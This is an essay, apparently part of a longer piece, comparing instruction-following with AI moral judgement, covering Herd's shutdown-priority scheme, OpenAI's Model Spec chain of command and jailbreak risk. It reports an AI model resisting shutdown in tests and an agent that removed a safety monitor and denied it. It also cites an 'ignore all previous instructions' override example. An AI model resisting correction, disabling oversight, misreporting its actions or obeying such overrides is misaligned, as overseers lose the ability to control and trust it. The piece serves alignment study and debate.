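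The person in this model can see the whole state of the world, including what the proxy leaves out, but real principals often can't. In the model's main example, a company's recommendation system optimises ad revenue and the quality of engagement but omits community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. A company that can't measure well-being may not notice its decline in time to issue a correction. Correction may also come too late to help, since the council can't undo a flood by moving the money back.

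Herd worries about the requirement that the robot accept correction. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he argues that current training teaches a model to fulfil the last instruction it received. A capable agent whose top priority is to fetch the coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or giving it another task, because either would stop the coffee from arriving.

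One answer is that nobody who asks for coffee means "even if I change my mind", so an AI that follows the intended meaning would treat the right to cancel as part of the order. That seems to be a correct reading of the request, but Herd's objection is about what training makes the agent pursue, so Bensinger's point about the genie applies here too.

There is a little evidence that the worry isn't purely theoretical. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested five models in four scenarios, two of which involved shutting the model down. Overall, o3 misbehaved by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it.

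Herd's proposed fix is to give the AI standing instructions that outrank any particular task. He first considers telling it to put future instructions ahead of the current one. But an AI that has shut down can't follow future instructions, so it would now have a reason to resist shutdown. He therefore adds another layer, which produces this ranking:

1. Shut down if the principal says so.
2. Stay open to the principal's future instructions.
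3. Carry out the most recent instruction.

He tentatively suggests that the first rule could also cover cases where the principal is missing or would probably want a shutdown. He calls the arrangement a "clumsy hack", but he thinks developers might try it, since current models are already fairly good at prioritising several goals.

The ranking is another incomplete statement of a goal. An agent could obey every future instruction and still pressure its principal into giving convenient ones, so Herd thinks the ranking may need careful wording to rule out coercion. If the agent follows the order of priorities strictly, it might devote all its effort to protecting its line of communication with the principal and never get to the coffee. The ranking also has to specify who may order a shutdown and what counts as one, for example whether the agent must stop any copies of itself. The principal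 can correct the ranking later only if the agent already accepts corrections.

Developers would also be adding these rules to models they train to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. Herd expects those goals to compete with instruction-following, and he thinks an AI with a long memory could gradually change how it interprets its priorities. He prefers Max Harms's proposal to make openness to correction the AI's only goal, which he thinks would avoid both the resistance to new orders and the competition between goals. He doubts developers will adopt it, because they would have to give up the mixture of training goals they already use.

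## Principal error: when the person giving instructions is wrong

Letting the principal replace a faulty order only helps if the principal can tell it was faulty. Gabriel thinks misinformed, irrational or harmful intentions may be a reason to limit the role intentions play, "no matter how good an AI is at following them".

Here are three orders that an AI could understand perfectly:

- A gardener believes that salt kills slugs and does vegetables no harm. He tells his AI to have the garden robot spread 20 kilos of it on his beds.
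- A man who is trying to give up gambling tells his AI to move all his savings into his betting account.
- A landlord wants an elderly tenant to leave. He asks for a letter telling her, falsely, that the city has condemned the building.

| Order | Literal follower | Intention follower | Constrained follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Spreads it | Spreads it where the slugs feed, or stops because he wants to save the vegetables | Spreads it if its only limit is harm to other people |
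| Savings | Moves the money | Moves the money in time for tonight's match | Moves the money if its limits protect only others, but may refuse if they protect him too |
| Letter | Writes it | Writes the version most likely to frighten her | Refuses |

The gardener's immediate intention is to have salt on the beds, and his further intention is to grow healthy vegetables. The two conflict because of his false belief about salt. An AI that acts on the further intention is already close to following informed preferences. The simplest remedy is to tell him what salt does to soil.

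The gambler already knows the odds, so more information won't help. Gabriel lists addiction and giving far too little weight to the future among the reasons people prefer things that harm them. Whether the AI should step in depends on whether its limits protect the principal, as Asimov's first law would, or only other people, as Mill's principle would.

In the landlord's case, the outcome is worse when the AI understands his intention better, because a clumsy letter might have led the tenant to call the city and check. An AI that follows what people intend rather than what they literally say is more useful to everyone who instructs it, including people with bad aims.

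### When nobody has given an instruction

Gabriel's point about speed concerns situations that no instruction covers. Suppose an AI buys electricity for a hospital in a market where prices change every few seconds. A storm multiplies the price by ten, and a second hospital is bidding for the same supply. Nobody has told the AI how much to pay or whether to leave any for the other hospital. It can't learn this from the managers' past behaviour either, because, as Gabriel notes, behaviour reveals little about preferences in rare situations such as emergencies.

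In the terms of Gabriel's footnote, an AI that only executes instructions has no instruction to follow here, whereas one with its own moral judgement could decide. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) offers a way to postpone the choice. The user and the assistant agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must pause. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until somebody approves a new one. The assistant may not exceed the scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest.

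The hospital's AI would therefore stop at its spending limit and wake a manager. That works well if the manager answers in time, but if the supply sells out in thirty seconds, the wait harms people even though nobody chose to wait. The hospital could set a wider scope, but then the AI would have to use its own judgement within it. OpenAI has since moved some way in that direction, writing in its October 2026 announcement that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

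### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI deals with most bad orders by ranking instructions according to their source. In the October 2025 version, the levels run from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec itself, mostly prohibitions, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models.
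4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Text from web pages, tools and quoted documents has no authority by default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should give another hint.

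The root level used to be called "platform" and shared its authority with the system level. Mowshowitz remarked of an earlier version that anyone at platform level could change the other rules. OpenAI separated the two levels in September 2025, so even its own system messages can no longer override a root rule, though the company can still rewrite the document.

To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then sets aside those that conflict with a higher-level instruction, those replaced by a later message at the same level, and those "suspected to be mistaken".

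That last category is narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI explains it through the letter-and-spirit rule, which is about slips and doubtful sources, such as pasted text that the user may not have read. The gardener meant salt and typed salt, so he made no slip. For people like him, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request runs against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. The assistant would warn him and, if he insisted, probably do as he asked.

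OpenAI limits refusal to listed harms. Its "red lines" rule out helping with violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, and other root rules cover direct physical harm and breaking the law. The landlord's letter is probably illegal, so the model should refuse to write it. But OpenAI doesn't want models to screen legal requests for their effect on society. In its example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the business, although a successful tobacco company would hurt far more people than the landlord could.

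The model must not act as an enforcer of law or morality, so it wouldn't report the landlord to the city on its own initiative. OpenAI leaves that decision to people. OpenAI monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

OpenAI kept this structure in the revision of 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" and the red lines the same. He noticed that OpenAI now describes the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaking the law, which he thinks is worse. Under the new text, the model should inform users and let them decide. OpenAI's example is a user who may later regret sending an angry email, but the rule would also cover the gambler.

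The document describes a target that OpenAI's models don't fully meet. A week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Who writes the limits

OpenAI gave its reasons for this design in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to leave people their autonomy and intellectual freedom, even when some would disagree with the result.

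Its second argument is about accountability. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide every boundary itself, and the public would have no written boundaries to debate.

The first argument is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI already makes moral judgments whenever it writes a root rule. The difference is in how many it makes. The second argument is stronger, because people can contest a short published list more easily than a model's verdicts on millions of separate requests.

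OpenAI's structure resembles Gabriel's nested scheme, but its limits match neither of his models, Mill and Asimov. OpenAI is stricter than Mill about harm to oneself. Its examples of harmful requests include one for self-harm instructions, and for users under 18 it adds rules against taking part in dangerous activities or substance misuse. It is more permissive than Asimov about harm to others, as the tobacco plan shows. It also reverses Asimov's third law by forbidding models to adopt self-preservation as a goal.

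The larger difference is who chooses the limits. Gabriel wants a fair process, so that some people don't simply impose their views on others. In OpenAI's scheme, as Newsroom America reports, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within those applications. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. OpenAI makes the decisions, but it collects public feedback, and Constantin reports that it is asking people where they disagree with the new balance.

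One of the aims in the 2025 text is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. People choosing rules without knowing their place in society would have little reason to include that aim. Its inclusion doesn't make the other rules unfair, but it is a reason to involve someone outside the company in writing them.

The chain also gives little protection against bad root rules, because no higher instruction can stop them the way a root rule can stop a user's bad order. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 text tells the model to flag disagreements with decisions and to support oversight and correction. This may expose OpenAI's mistakes, though only OpenAI can fix them.

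Written limits have gaps, like any other instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared several models' responses in 300,000 scenarios. In more than 220,000 of them, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly about which values to favour, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers also linked the scenarios with the most disagreement to problems in OpenAI's Spec. Without that link, the disagreement could just reflect differences between companies' rules. They studied a 2025 version of the Spec, which OpenAI has since revised several times.

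### The case for obedience

Several writers still want AI to do what people tell it. In "Machines of Faithful Obedience" (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants AI that follows the words and intent of our instructions and reports faithfully on what it does. He accepts that this would not guarantee a good outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses instruction-following for a narrower purpose in "Giving AIs safe motivations" (2025). If developers can make a model follow instructions reliably, even in situations too dangerous to test, they can instruct it not to go rogue.

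Herd's case for instruction-following, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, is mostly practical. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and they want to keep control of what they build. An obedient AI can also be useful in aligning itself and its successors, because people can order it to be honest and to help. Herd also values the room for correction, which helps with bad orders because somebody may still be able to cancel them.

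Herd concedes that instruction-following makes safety depend on "notoriously unreliable systems: humans". Their orders may be foolish, malicious or accidentally catastrophic. Even so, he would probably vote for it over value alignment for the first human-level AI, though he protests that nobody should be building one yet.

He also leaves open who the principal is. An AI needs to know whom to obey if its principal dies, how to detect an impostor, and what to do when members of a group disagree. OpenAI's chain of command settles conflicts between levels of authority, but within a level the AI follows the later message, so if two company directors share an account and disagree, it obeys whoever typed last.

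People without authority can also take control by "jailbreaking" a model, or using prompts to trick it into breaking its rules. Herd assumed in 2025 that experts could do this to every new model within about an hour. Stronger training in obedience could make this worse, because the model would also become more willing to obey intruders. Herd suggests monitoring and limiting access, but expects neither to work perfectly.

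The danger grows with the number of principals. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving a catastrophic order, independently of the others, and nobody can stop an order once it is given. With n principals, the chance of at least one such order in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for a thousand principals.

People who hope for a balance of power would reject the assumption that nobody can stop the order, since the other 999 principals have powerful AIs too. Herd doubts those AIs would be enough to stop it, because he thinks such technology would probably favour whoever attacks first. He would rather keep the number of principals small, with governments taking control early and the United States and China agreeing to prevent the technology from spreading. He cites the cooperation between the United States and Russia to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But with few principals,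 much more depends on each of them being wise and decent, and outsiders have less power to resist if they aren't.

### The case for judgement in the AI itself

A reader who replied to Herd argues that AI will need values of its own sooner than he expects. They call refusal training a reflex that is neither robust nor well considered. As AI becomes more capable, people will find many more ways to ask for something that harms others, sometimes without realising it. Developers can't list them all, so the AI has to work out and weigh the consequences for other people, which requires it to apply human values well.

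The landlord's letter supports this argument. Probably no one wrote a rule about false notices of condemnation, so a model that refuses to write the letter has to recognise the harm from something more general. OpenAI's rule against breaking the law covers this letter, but a cruel but legal one could do almost as much damage.

But a model that can be persuaded by moral reasons can also be persuaded by bad ones. The landlord could claim that the building is about to collapse and that only an official-sounding letter will persuade the tenant to go. The model may have no way to check. OpenAI tells its models not to let such arguments change how they read higher-level rules, even if a user says that thousands of people will die. A model that weighs consequences has to take such claims seriously. The reader who wants more judgement admits that current models have trouble applying values consistently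 and resisting special pleading.

Herd accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that developers might mix instruction-following with values, and that the values could come to dominate, by accident or on purpose. He had assumed that developers would give obedience priority because losing the ability to correct an AI would be such a serious loss, but he isn't certain that value alignment would fail. He and his critic also agree on an option between complying and refusing, in which the AI passes a worrying request to the company that hosts it. Automated checks would come first, and people would review accounts that raise concerns unusually often.

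Developers differ on this too. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the gap. OpenAI removed entire sections on loving humanity and being curious as part of what it called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to give those sections more authority, and he objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

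OpenAI doesn't rely on rules alone, however. In March 2026, it wrote that trust in more autonomous systems will increasingly depend on broader dispositions, including "reasoning well about human values in context". Both approaches therefore require an AI that understands morality. They differ on whether it may refuse an order because of a moral judgement that isn't written down as a rule.

Herd and his critic disagree partly about timing. Herd hopes that people will use obedient AI to help work out how to give later systems good values. His critic agrees with the plan but wants the values earlier. The plan also requires the people in charge of an obedient AI to give up some of their power over its successors, but Herd counts the desire to keep control among the reasons developers will choose obedience.
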